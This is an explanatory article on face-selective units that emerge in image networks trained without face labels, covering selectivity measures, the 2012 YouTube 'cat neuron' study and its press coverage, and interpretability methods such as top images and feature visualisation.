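# Face-responsive neurons in vision networks that were never trained to recognise faces

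## What a face-responsive unit is and how its selectivity is measured

A face-responsive unit is a number inside an image network that tends to be high when the picture shows a face and low otherwise. Engineers expect to find such units in a face recogniser, but researchers have also found them in networks built for other tasks, such as sorting photographs into dog breeds and household objects or reconstructing video frames, where faces were not among the labels. Brain scientists study these units as a model of how a preference for faces could arise. For people who study AI systems, they are a small, checkable example of a network containing something nobody specified.

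### Face cells and the grandmother neuron

The search for face-responsive units began with physiologists recording from the temporal cortex of monkeys, who found neurons that fire more for faces than for other things and named them face cells. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006), in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, to locate the largest face-preferring region in two macaques, and then recorded from single neurons there. Of the neurons that responded to pictures, 97% were strongly face-selective, meaning their average response to faces was at least twice their response to other objects.

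Humans have a comparable region, the fusiform face area. Kanwisher and colleagues found an area in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that was significantly more active when people looked at faces than at assorted common objects, as described in *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*. Researchers still dispute whether the area is specific to faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) cites reports that visual experience can also produce selectivity there for cars or birds, which would make faces one well-practised category among others.

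The "grandmother neuron" is an old, half-joking idea that a single cell might stand for a single familiar thing, such as one's grandmother. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, said this idea inspired them to look for a face detector in a network trained without labels. The best-known evidence for it in humans is a neuron that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But the experimenters could show the patient only about 100 images, and *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) cites an estimate that 50 to 150 other images would have activated the same cell. Researchers can largely avoid this problem with a network, because they can run every training image through it and record every unit.

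### Layers, units and channels

AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier on which most of this work rests, takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and passes it through five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across its input. At each stop it computes

activation = max(0, w · p + b)

where p is the patch of input under the filter, w is the filter's list of weights and b is a constant. The "max" turns negative results into zero. In the first layer each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time, and there are 96 such filters. Some layers then apply pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones, so their units draw on larger parts of the picture and on more complicated patterns.

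A unit is one filter applied at one position, and a channel is all the units that share a filter. The fifth convolutional layer, Conv5, has 256 channels, each laid out on a 13 × 13 grid. It is followed by two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each and a final layer of 1,000 units, one for each ImageNet category.

Training starts from random weights. For each labelled photograph, the training program compares the network's 1,000 outputs with the correct label and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The label determines what the last layer should output, but it doesn't directly determine how any unit in Conv5 should respond. A face-responsive unit in Conv5 may have developed because it lowers the error on some category or as a by-product of features that do, or it may have been there before training began.

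Le and colleagues trained their network without labels, and its training objective contained no categories. The network learned by minimising the sum of the squared difference between each video frame and the network's reconstruction of it, and a sparsity penalty that encouraged the network to group similar features together.

### No face class, no faces, no training

"Nobody trained it on faces" can describe three quite different situations, and the conclusions do not carry over from one to another.

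The most common type of network never trained to recognise faces is one with no face class among its labels. Networks trained on standard ImageNet are an example, since Baek and colleagues note that the dataset contains images of faces but no class labelled as faces. The video network of Le and colleagues is another, as it was trained without any labels on frames that included many people. A face unit in such a network shows that face labels are unnecessary, but exposure to faces may still be necessary. If the network was trained with other labels, a face may well help predict one of them.

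A stricter case is a network trained on images without faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues used face-detection software and two human raters to remove images containing faces from ImageNet, then trained AlexNet on the rest. If the screening caught every face, any face unit in this network must come from features learned on other objects. However, to test whether the network could sort faces, Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of it using face pictures.

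Finally, some networks have had no training at all. Baek and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet whose convolutional layers had random weights. Any preference for faces in such a network comes from its layered architecture, the particular random filters and the choice of test pictures. The word "untrained" should refer only to such networks, although writers sometimes also apply it to networks trained without a face label.

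### Putting a number on a preference

The usual measure comes from monkey physiology. Take a unit whose activation averages 6 on faces and 2 on other images. Its face-selectivity index is

(6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5

An index of 0 means equal responses to faces and non-faces, and 1 means a response to faces only. At 1/3, the response to faces is twice the response to non-faces, and at 0.5 it is three times as large. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, applied the index to network units and called a unit face-selective if it scored above 1/3. For comparison, *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports mean values of 0.63 and 0.64 for recording sites in the face patches of two macaques, meaning the response to faces was roughly four and a half times as large.

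If researchers first subtract the response to a blank image, as Raman and Hosoya did, a unit's response to objects can be negative. The formula can then give a value above the usual maximum of 1. For example, responses of 6 to faces and −2 to objects give 8/4 = 2. Raman and Hosoya set such cases to 1.

The index uses the average over all non-face images, and an average can hide a close rival. Xu and colleagues therefore used the selective ratio, the activation to faces divided by the activation to the next-best category. They added lifetime sparseness, which describes how widely a channel responds across categories:

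S = (mean activation)² / mean of (activation²)

A channel that responds equally to all categories has S = 1. S falls as the response concentrates on fewer categories, so a smaller value means higher selectivity. The formula treats all categories alike, so a channel that responds only to chairs has the same S as one that responds only to faces. S therefore measures selectivity for faces only if another test has shown that the channel prefers them.

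Here are two invented units, each tested on faces and four other categories. Both average 6 on faces and 2 on everything else.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation to faces | 6 | 6 |
| Activation to the other four categories | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 1, 1, 1 |
| Face-selectivity index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Selective ratio | 3 | 1.2 |
| Lifetime sparseness, raw activations | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Lifetime sparseness, activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

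Both units are well above the threshold of 1/3. On the selective ratio, however, Unit B barely prefers faces. If its second-strongest category were cats, one could reasonably call it a detector of furry or rounded heads. When sparseness is calculated from raw activations, Unit B looks more selective than Unit A, because A responds at least slightly to every category. Rescaling each unit's responses so that the lowest category is 0 and the highest is 1 reverses the order. Xu and colleagues rescaled activations to the range 0 to 1 before calculating sparseness, so their values should not be compared with values from unscaled activations.

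Face-selective channels can differ widely in how strongly they prefer faces. In the ordinary AlexNet, Xu and colleagues found such channels with selective ratios from 1.43 to 6.66. All of them had passed the same significance test, which shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance but doesn't measure how large it is.

Unlike the measures above, d′ (d-prime) accounts for how much a unit's response varies from one face to the next. It divides the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of the responses. If Unit A's activations have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, d′ is 4 and the responses to faces hardly overlap with the rest. If the standard deviation is 4, d′ is 1 and the overlap is large. The index is 0.5 in both cases. Baek and colleagues use the d′ formula but call the result a face-selectivity index, so a score of 0.5 in their paper means that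 the averages lie half a standard deviation apart. In Raman and Hosoya's paper, the same score means that the average response to faces is three times the average response to other images. Both formulas remain in use, and *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, a recent study of face cells, defines both.

### A preference is not a detector

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several selectivity measures to the same AlexNet units, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Their examples are ImageNet categories, but the lesson about measuring selectivity applies directly to faces.

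One unit in the first fully connected layer looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most are Monarchs. Its class-selectivity score, which has the same form as the face index, is 0.92. But those 59 images are only about 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarch photographs in the collection, and 72 others produced an activation of exactly zero. Lowering the activation threshold to include more Monarchs also includes other images. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs.

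Gale and colleagues treat that last figure as strong evidence against calling the unit a detector, but it depends a good deal on how rare Monarchs were in the test. They made up about one in 580 of the images, so even a small error rate on the other 579 produces more false alarms than hits. At the same threshold, the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate average 91%, so the unit would look rather good on a test with equal numbers of Monarchs and other pictures. Studies of face units often use test sets with a far higher proportion of faces than ordinary photographs would supply, which makes the units look more selective.

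Different measures can give different preferred categories for the same unit. Gale and colleagues generated pictures to activate one Conv5 channel strongly, and every participant who viewed them saw an object, which they identified as a dog. The single photograph that activated the channel most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

A unit with a low class-selectivity score may still carry information about faces. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) introduced this score, which Gale and colleagues tested, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They warned that a unit carrying a little information about every class would score low. A network could use such units together to separate faces from objects, even if no single unit were highly selective for faces.

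### Why counts from different papers do not compare

Papers often report how many face units a network has, but counts from different papers may not be comparable. Xu and colleagues found four in Conv5 of the ordinary AlexNet, while Baek and colleagues found about 250 in Conv5 of AlexNet with random weights. This difference alone doesn't show that training destroyed most of the face units.

Xu and colleagues counted channels. They averaged each filter's activation over all its positions and tested which of the 256 averages were selective for faces. Baek and colleagues counted units, of which Conv5 has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264. They treated the same filter at two positions as two units because its selectivity differed from place to place. Four channels are 1.6% of the channels, and 250 units are 0.6% of the units. A channel that was selective for faces at every position would add 169 units to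 Baek and colleagues' count. But they found that their units did not come mainly from any particular filter, so averaging over positions might have left few or no face-selective channels.

The studies also used different tests, which affects which units qualify. Baek and colleagues required a higher response to faces than to each of five comparison classes (hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces), in greyscale pictures matched for brightness, contrast and size. Xu and colleagues used ordinary photographs from 204 categories and, unlike Baek and colleagues, corrected their significance threshold for the number of comparisons. A monkey study, *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, compared faces with bodies and fruit. Raman and Hosoya suspect that even simple low-level units meet the standard criterion, because photographs of faces share features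 that an edge-like filter can detect, such as the strong contrast around the eyes.

Many papers use "neuron" to mean a channel, but in the 2012 network of Le and colleagues it means a single unit that takes input from a single region of the image. The channel meaning doesn't apply there because the network didn't share filters across positions.

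## Scoring every neuron on labelled photographs in the 2012 YouTube study

In June 2012, Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford presented a network that had trained for three days on unlabelled still frames from YouTube. One of its neurons responded more strongly to human faces than to other images, though newspapers mostly covered the network as the computer that learned to recognise cats. The researchers had wanted to find out whether a face detector could be learned from unlabelled images alone, contrary to what they took to be the common intuition in their field. Engineers usually built face detectors from a large collection of images that people had marked as containing a face, often with a box drawn around it.

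In 2009 another group had already obtained a face detector by training a network on photographs of faces without using the labels. Le and colleagues wanted to use unsorted pictures instead, because they thought that choosing and aligning the faces beforehand still involved a degree of supervision.

### The frames and the network

The researchers took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos to avoid near-duplicates. The frames were in colour and measured 200 × 200 pixels, while similar research at the time typically used 32 × 32. To estimate how common faces were, the researchers cut 100,000 random 60 × 60 pixel patches from the frames and ran standard face-detection software on them, which found a face in fewer than 3%. The share of whole frames containing a face may be much higher, because each frame has room for nine such patches without overlap and the software would miss a face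 too large to fit in one.

The network has three stages, each with the same three layers. In the filtering layer, a neuron computes a weighted sum over a patch of 18 × 18 values. In the pooling layer, a neuron squares the filter outputs in a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, adds them up and takes the square root, so its output is high if any of those filters responds strongly. The normalisation layer subtracts from each value the weighted average of its neighbours and divides by their overall strength, which evens out differences in contrast across the picture. Because of the subtraction, this layer's activations can be negative, unlike those in AlexNet.

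The network had a billion adjustable weights. Other large networks of the time had around 10 million, according to Le and colleagues. One copy of the network took up 169 machines, and training used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

### What the training rewarded

Each stage had its own cost, and the training program adjusted the weights to make the sum of the three costs as small as possible. For one stage, the cost of a single image is

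‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

Here x is the stage's input, which is the frame for the first stage and the previous stage's output for each later one. W₁ᵀx is the list of filter outputs, and W₂ turns that list back into an approximation of x. The first term, the reconstruction error, is large if the filters discard information needed to rebuild x.

The second term penalises activity in the pooling layer. Hⱼ selects the filters in pool j and gives them equal, fixed weights, and ε is a small constant. λ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the weight of this term relative to the first.

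Suppose there are two pools of two filters each, and an image makes two of the four filters output 1 and the others 0. Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when both active filters are in the same pool, at √(1 + 1) + 0, or about 1.41, than when they are in different pools, at 1 + 1 = 2. Training can therefore lower the penalty by putting filters that tend to be active together into the same pool. The pool then responds to several related patterns, and its output can stay high when a picture changes from one of them to another.

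Neither term rewards a preference for faces as such. It can pay off only if it helps to rebuild video frames with little activity.

### How the search worked

Labels entered only after training. Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face photographs, and the remaining 23,974 were a random sample from ImageNet. They resized the images to fit the area that a top-layer neuron can see, so no neuron had to find a small face in a large scene. Then they scored each neuron separately:

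1. Record the neuron's lowest and highest activation over the test images.
2. Place 20 equally spaced thresholds between those two values.
3. At each threshold, count every image above it as "face" and every other image as "no face", and work out the percentage of correct answers.
4. Keep the best of the 20 percentages as the neuron's score.

The best neuron in the network scored 81.7%. Its threshold was 0, and faces tended to produce positive activations and other images negative ones.

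That score needs a comparison, because a program that answers "no face" to every image would be right 64.8% of the time on this test. The table lists several comparisons from Le and colleagues, along with their results for human bodies and cat faces. The error counts for faces are calculated from the percentages.

| Method | Faces | Errors on 37,000 face-test images | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
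| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 13,026 | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron, same network with random weights | 67.0% | about 12,200 | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Six-layer autoencoder | 70.9% | about 10,800 | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Best first-layer neuron | 71.0% | about 10,700 | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Three-layer autoencoder | 72.3% | about 10,200 | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| K-means clustering | 72.5% | about 10,200 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
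| Best linear filter | 74.0% | about 9,600 | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron, network retrained without normalisation | 78.5% | about 8,000 | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best neuron, full network | 81.7% | about 6,800 | 76.7% | 74.8% |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and K-means sorts image patches into groups of similar ones. Le and colleagues trained both on the same 1,000 machines for three days and tuned their settings for the best performance they could get, so these were serious baselines.

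The most informative comparison is with the linear filter, a random patch from the training images. Each patch was the size of a test image, and the researchers compared it directly with every test image. They tried 100,000 patches and kept the best. Its score was more than halfway from the score for always answering "no face" to that of the best neuron, which suggests that crude pattern matching is enough for a fair amount of the test.

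### What 81.7% amounts to

The best neuron made about 6,800 errors, roughly half the 13,026 made by always answering "no face" and about 30% fewer than the best linear filter made. This is a substantial result for a single neuron in a network trained without labels.

Accuracy combines missed faces and false alarms into one figure, and the 6,800 errors were some mix of the two. If all of them were missed faces, the neuron would have missed 52% of the faces in the test, and if all were false alarms, it would have responded to 28% of the other pictures.

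The composition of the test set also affects the score, and could raise or lower it. ImageNet contains many photographs of people, and Le and colleagues do not describe removing them from the distractors. If a neuron responded to a face in one of those photographs, the response would have counted as an error. The faces and the distractors also came from two separate collections, so a neuron could have scored higher by responding to other differences between them, such as the background or the way photographers framed their subjects. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

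### Choosing the best neuron on the test images

Le and colleagues describe their 37,000 images as a hold-out set. They kept these images out of training, but used them to pick the neuron and its threshold and to report its accuracy. The usual precaution is to pick the neuron and threshold on one half of the images and report accuracy on the other. Without this split, some of the reported accuracy may be due to luck.

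Luck probably explains only a small part of the gap of nearly 17 percentage points. With 37,000 images, chance variation in which photographs ended up in the test moves one neuron's accuracy by about 0.2 points (one standard error). If there were a million neurons to choose from, each tried at 20 thresholds, the luckiest of those 20 million attempts would rarely gain more than six standard errors, or 1.2 points.

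The random-weights comparison supports the same conclusion more directly. The best neuron from the same architecture before any training reached only 67.0%. Selecting the best untrained neuron therefore added 2.2 percentage points over the constant answer, and training added the other 14.7. The linear filter also benefited from selection, since it was the best of 100,000 on the same test images. Baek and colleagues later got much more out of random weights, using a different architecture and test.

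Choosing the neuron this way has another problem, which a larger test set would not fix. The search picks the neuron that best separates Labeled Faces in the Wild from ImageNet. If its accuracy depends partly on how those two collections differ, it will be less accurate on photographs from elsewhere, and Le and colleagues did not report its accuracy on a second collection of faces. They also reported only the best neuron's score, so readers cannot tell whether the network had one such neuron or hundreds.

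### Why it would not work as a face detector

Faces made up 35% of the test images, but they are much rarer in ordinary pictures. The software gave an upper limit of 3% for patches of the YouTube frames. At that rate, 30 out of 1,000 patches would contain a face. If the neuron is 81.7% accurate both on faces and on everything else, it would respond to about 25 of those 30 patches and to about 178 of the 970 without a face. About seven out of eight responses would then be false alarms, and a program that always answered "no face" would be right 97% of the time. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more faces.

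Gale and colleagues suggest that, to be called a detector, a unit should at least have some threshold at which it catches more members of the category than it misses and produces more hits than false alarms, which is a reasonable minimum. The face neuron almost certainly meets it on its own test set. It made 6,800 errors in total, so its hits must exceed its false alarms by more than 6,000, and they also exceed its misses unless nearly every error was a missed face. If 3% of the images were faces, it would fail by a wide margin, on the same assumption as before.

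Under Gale and colleagues' strict definition, a grandmother cell must respond more strongly to every member of its category than to any non-member. A neuron that makes 6,800 errors at its best threshold falls far short of this. Unlike the grandmother cell in the old joke, it also does not single out any one person.

Nothing in the trained network shows which neuron responds to faces. Le and colleagues found that neuron and set its threshold using 13,026 photographs that they already knew to be faces. The network was trained without labels, but anyone wanting to use the neuron would need some, although far fewer might be enough.

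### Bodies, cats and turned heads

The researchers repeated the search with human bodies and cats, which are also common on YouTube. The body test used black-and-white pictures from a pedestrian-detection benchmark, and the cat test used 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 random ImageNet images. They kept the proportion of positive images the same as in the face test, so always answering "no" scores 64.8% in every column of the table.

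The best body neuron reached 76.7% accuracy, making about 8,600 errors, compared with 13,026 for answering no to every image. The best cat-face neuron reached 74.8%, making about 7,200 errors, compared with 10,000 for the same baseline. (Le and colleagues give slightly different figures in their table, 76.8% and 74.6%.) The famous cat neuron was the weakest of the three, removing 28% of the baseline errors, compared with about half for the face neuron.

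A neuron might score well on faces because it matches one particular arrangement of light and dark patches, and that match would fail as soon as the face moved. To check this, Le and colleagues enlarged, shrank and shifted 10 face images and plotted the face neuron's average response. To test turned heads, they used 10 sequences of photographs, each showing one person's head rotating. They concluded that the neuron still responds to faces under all of these changes.

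The network's design didn't guarantee this tolerance. The network did not share filters across positions, so different filters processed a shifted face, and pooling by itself covers only small shifts. But the test used only 10 images, and an average can hide individual faces on which the response collapsed. The test also did not measure whether the neuron still distinguished a turned or shrunken face from other objects. The result makes it less likely that the neuron matches a fixed template, but it doesn't show how often the neuron detects tilted or distant faces.

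Le and colleagues also retrained the network on frames without faces, a control that later experiments used too. They measured what the face neuron responds to, but they did not switch it off to see what the network would lose or test whether it could tell one person from another.

### A second route to the same result

People who film videos tend to put faces in the middle of the picture at a comfortable size. This framing sorts the images to some extent even without labels, and it could have been what made a face neuron possible. Coates, Karpathy and Ng removed most of this help in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* by cutting 57 million patches of 32 × 32 pixels at random places and scales from 1.4 million YouTube thumbnails. Most patches showed clutter or fragments of objects, and the researchers estimated that far fewer than 0.1% contained a well-framed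 face.

They also used much simpler learning methods, which grouped similar patches and then similar filters. Out of 150,000 learned features, the best one for faces scored 86%. A linear filter trained on labelled faces scored 77%, and the best filter that worked on whole patches without the lower layers scored 64%.

These percentages measure the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are real faces) against recall (the share of faces found) as the threshold varies, so the 86% cannot be compared directly with the 81.7% accuracy reported by Le and colleagues. The measure penalises a feature that produces many false alarms for each hit, and the test contained several hundred thousand non-faces and tens of thousands of faces. In that respect, it was more demanding than a single accuracy figure. However, Coates and colleagues used labels to search for their best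 feature, and they also took their faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, so some of the doubts about the earlier test apply here too.

Still, two different methods produced face-preferring features from unsorted YouTube pictures, and the second used 240 processor cores instead of 16,000. This means that neither the first network's billion weights nor its particular training objective was essential. Other researchers nevertheless kept building larger networks. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015) reported preliminary work on an unsupervised network with 15 billion parameters, trained on about 99 million Flickr images.

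### The cat neuron in the press

Google's public announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (Dean and Ng, 2012), describes only one neuron, which learned to respond to cats, and does not mention human faces. The New York Times story, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), also focuses on the cat and mentions human faces and body parts in a late paragraph. It quotes Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the system "basically invented the concept of a cat".

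Le and colleagues found a neuron that separated pictures of cat faces from random ImageNet pictures with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no" every time. They wrote that the network had learned the concepts of faces, cat faces and human bodies, and that its neurons functioned as detectors for them. Reporters exaggerated less than it may seem from the numbers, because the researchers had already jumped from a neuron's selective response to a learned concept.

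Some errors originated in press coverage. The BBC's *Google computer works out how to spot cats* opened by saying that the team had trained the network to recognise cats, which it had not. Netimperative, a trade publication, printed the three accuracies of 81.7%, 76.7% and 74.8%, but readers who don't know about the 64.8% baseline will think the results are much better than they are. Smithsonian Magazine said the network was able to create its own image of a cat's face, but the researchers computed that image by searching for the input that would most activate the chosen neuron.

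In a separate experiment, Le and colleagues added classifiers to a network that had learned from unlabelled images, then retrained the whole network on labelled ImageNet photographs. It assigned 15.8% of images to the correct category out of about 22,000, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system, a relative gain of 70%. Datamation conflated this result with the one from unlabelled images and reported that the system had taught itself to recognise cats and 19,999 other items. Dean and Ng had said in the announcement that the gain involved labelled data.

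Learning from unlabelled images accounts for only 2.2 of the 6.5 percentage points gained over the earlier system. The same network, trained from random weights on the labelled photographs alone, reached 13.6% accuracy.

Andrew Ng, who led the project with Dean, described the search for a cat neuron in an NPR interview, WKMS's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012). The team guessed that cats would be common on YouTube, collected pictures with and without cats, and checked whether any neuron responded mainly to the cat pictures. Ng said that finding a cat had not been the point and that he was sure the network had learned many other things. This method could not reveal them, because it can only score a neuron against a category that someone has already thought of and collected photographs for.

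## Looking at single units with top images, live video and synthesised pictures

Le and colleagues started from a category and searched for a neuron that matched it. Researchers can also start from a unit, look at what activates it and work out the category. They don't need a labelled test set, and they may come across a face unit without looking for one. But the result depends on a person's judgement about what a handful of pictures have in common.

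### Top images and highlighted pixels

The simplest way to study a unit is to run many photographs through the network and display the ones that activate it most. A convolutional channel has an activation at every position, so researchers often show only the patch of each photograph that produced its highest activation. If the top nine patches all contain a human face, "face detector" is the obvious name for the channel.

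Nine patches are a very small and extreme sample, though. The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so the top nine come from fewer than one in 100,000, and they don't show what activates the channel half as strongly. One remedy is to look at images from the whole range of activations. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) did this for a unit that responds to Donald Trump in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The researchers labelled about 650 images by hand and found that more than 90% of those with very high activations were related to Trump. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the unit more weakly, so a list of top images would have shown only Trump.

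Photographs of faces also usually include hair, a neck and shoulders, and the top images alone don't show which of these the channel responds to. Some researchers therefore highlight the responsible pixels. In deconvolution, a method Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013, a program works backwards from the unit's activation through the layers to the image, producing a picture of the parts that contributed. If only the eyes and nose stand out, the shoulders probably didn't matter.

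Highlighting explains a unit's response to one photograph at a time, so it cannot correct a bad choice of photographs. The highlighting itself can also mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) points out that many saliency maps, which highlight the image regions that influence a network's decision, failed simple sanity checks.

### Channel 151 on a webcam

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, released free software that displays a network's activations in response to live webcam video. They trained a network nearly identical to AlexNet on ImageNet. The software shows each Conv5 channel as a small greyscale image with the same layout as the camera picture, so a channel's response to something on the left of the scene appears on the left of the image.

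Channel 151, one of 256, responded to faces. The nine training images that activated it most were all human faces, but it also responded to a cat's face on camera and to lions' faces in a photograph. The researchers report that the response persisted across changes in the face's scale, pose, lighting and surroundings. The number 151 is arbitrary, because a second training run would put the channels in a different order.

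Live video lets a user change one thing at a time, which a fixed list of top images doesn't allow. The user can hold up a hand to test whether a channel responds to skin colour, or cover their face to test whether it responds to shoulders.

ImageNet's 1,000 categories leave out most common household objects, so a webcam view of a person often contains nothing that the network has a label for. In those cases, camera noise alone noticeably changed the network's output probabilities, while the Conv5 channels were much steadier. The stable response to faces would therefore have been missed by looking only at the output.

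Yosinski and colleagues found channels in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers that seemed to respond to recognisable things, including faces, text, flowers and fruit. They had expected the network to spread its information over many channels at every layer. Faces and text are not ImageNet categories, but the researchers argue that the network learns to identify them because they are "useful partial information" for choosing a label later on. They also cite networks trained to name scenes, which had developed units for objects such as chairs.

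The explanation is easy to accept for cats and lions, because ImageNet has categories for both, so a channel that responds to their faces directly helps the network name them. For people, the benefit has to be indirect. A human face might, for example, make "sunglasses" or "bow tie" a more likely label. The top nine images for channel 151 were all human, which fits poorly with the idea that the channel developed for animals and responds to human faces only by accident. Yosinski and colleagues did not test their explanation by switching the channel off to see which labels the network then predicted less accurately.

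They also gave no selectivity index, hit rate or count of false alarms for the channel. People judged that it tolerates changes in pose and lighting by watching it respond. These observations are good evidence that the channel responds to several kinds of face in varied conditions, but they give little indication of how often it responds to things that are not faces.

### The dog channel that responded to flowers

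Channel 2 in the same layer shows how top images can mislead. Its top nine images were all dog faces, so its highlighted pixels showed only dogs. But when the researchers pointed the webcam at a scene that included a flowered blanket, the channel also responded to the flowers.

A researcher who saw only the top images would have called channel 2 a dog-face detector. It responds most strongly to dog faces, but not only to them. Discovering this was partly luck, because it depended on a flowered blanket being in front of the camera. Nobody knows what channel 151 would have responded to in a room with different objects.

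Both channels responded to something missing from their top nine images, but Yosinski and colleagues described them differently. They concluded that channel 151 detects different types of faces, because people, cats and lions seem to belong together, and that channel 2 responds to dog faces and also to flowers. The network has no such grouping, and each channel might be responding to some visual pattern that its triggers share.

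Physiologists likewise find it hard to tell whether face cells in monkeys are selective for faces as a category or for visual features that faces tend to have. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* that these cells also respond to some extent to clocks, fruits and single eyes.

### Synthesising a picture by gradient ascent

Instead of searching through photographs, a researcher can compute a picture that activates the unit strongly. The picture usually starts as random noise, and a program then changes it in many small steps while the network's weights stay fixed. Yosinski and colleagues write each step as

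x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Here x is the current picture and a is the unit's activation for it. The gradient, ∂a/∂x, is how fast the activation changes as each pixel value increases. η is the step size, and r is a regulariser, an operation that tidies the picture after the step. If the gradient is 0.5 for one pixel and −0.2 for another, and η is 10, the program adds 5 to the first pixel, subtracts 2 from the second and then applies r.

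The procedure stops at a picture that no small change can improve, but a very different picture might activate the unit more. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) makes this point about gradient ascent in general. Yosinski and colleagues made use of this limitation by running the procedure from several random starts. The differences between the resulting pictures roughly indicate how much variation the unit tolerates.

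Without a regulariser, a synthesised picture is mostly noise that activates the unit strongly but that people can't recognise as anything. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain why fine patterns dominate. In the first layer, the filters for the finest edges had an average activation of 5.4, compared with 90 for the coarsest. To use both, the next layer probably needs larger weights on the fine filters. The gradient passes back through these weights, so fine patterns in the picture grow faster. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, attributes these patterns partly to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, but adds that nobody fully understands the cause.

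Yosinski and colleagues used four regularisers and subtracted the average ImageNet image from every input, so a pixel set to zero has the average colour for its position.

| Regulariser | What it does to the picture | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | Multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1 | A few extreme pixel values dominating the picture |
| Gaussian blur | Blurs the picture, for example after every fourth step | Fine, high-frequency patterns |
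| Clipping by size | Sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero | Faint patterns filling the areas around the main object |
| Clipping by contribution | Sets to zero the pixels that affect the activation least, estimated as pixel value times gradient | The same clutter, judged by its effect instead of its brightness |

The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. Most of the pictures in their paper come from a combination with very slight decay, some blur and no clipping.

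Later researchers added stronger constraints. Some shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly at random before each step, which suppresses patterns that work only at an exact position. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a method that keeps constant how much coarse and fine detail the picture contains and changes only how that detail lines up, so the result stays closer to natural images. Other researchers search only among pictures that a second, image-generating network can produce.

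Using a second network to generate the images gives the most realistic pictures, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it can then be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the generator. This matters for face units because a generator trained on photographs of people can add a nose and mouth, which blurring cannot do. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says that even hand-made regularisers may introduce biases from outside the network.

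The main argument for synthesis is that it separates features that cause a unit's response from features that merely accompany them. The program changes pixels to raise the unit's activation, so if shoulders appear in the picture, they probably contribute to the response. Synthesis can also reveal features that the top images miss. For channel 2, the synthesised pictures partly showed the flowers, which appeared in none of the top nine photographs.

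### Face and head units in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an ImageNet classifier with nine blocks of layers, named mixed3a to mixed5b. *Feature Visualization — Appendix* has synthesised pictures for the channels in each block. They include dog eyes in mixed4a, and dog snouts and primates in mixed4d. In the last block, most pictures are collages that make little sense.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied how InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Some channels respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right. Over three layers, these channels form two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other at each step. Later channels combine the two and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Some intermediate channels respond to a head with a neck, and their weights favour the head only on the correct side of the neck.

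Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this orderly arrangement, since a simpler network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They identified the arrangement from the weights between channels, so the finding doesn't rest only on how the pictures look. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) later found a compatible pattern by using a second network to describe each layer's activations with a small number of active features. From mixed4b to mixed4e, features for animal parts in specific positions gave way to features for animal parts in general.

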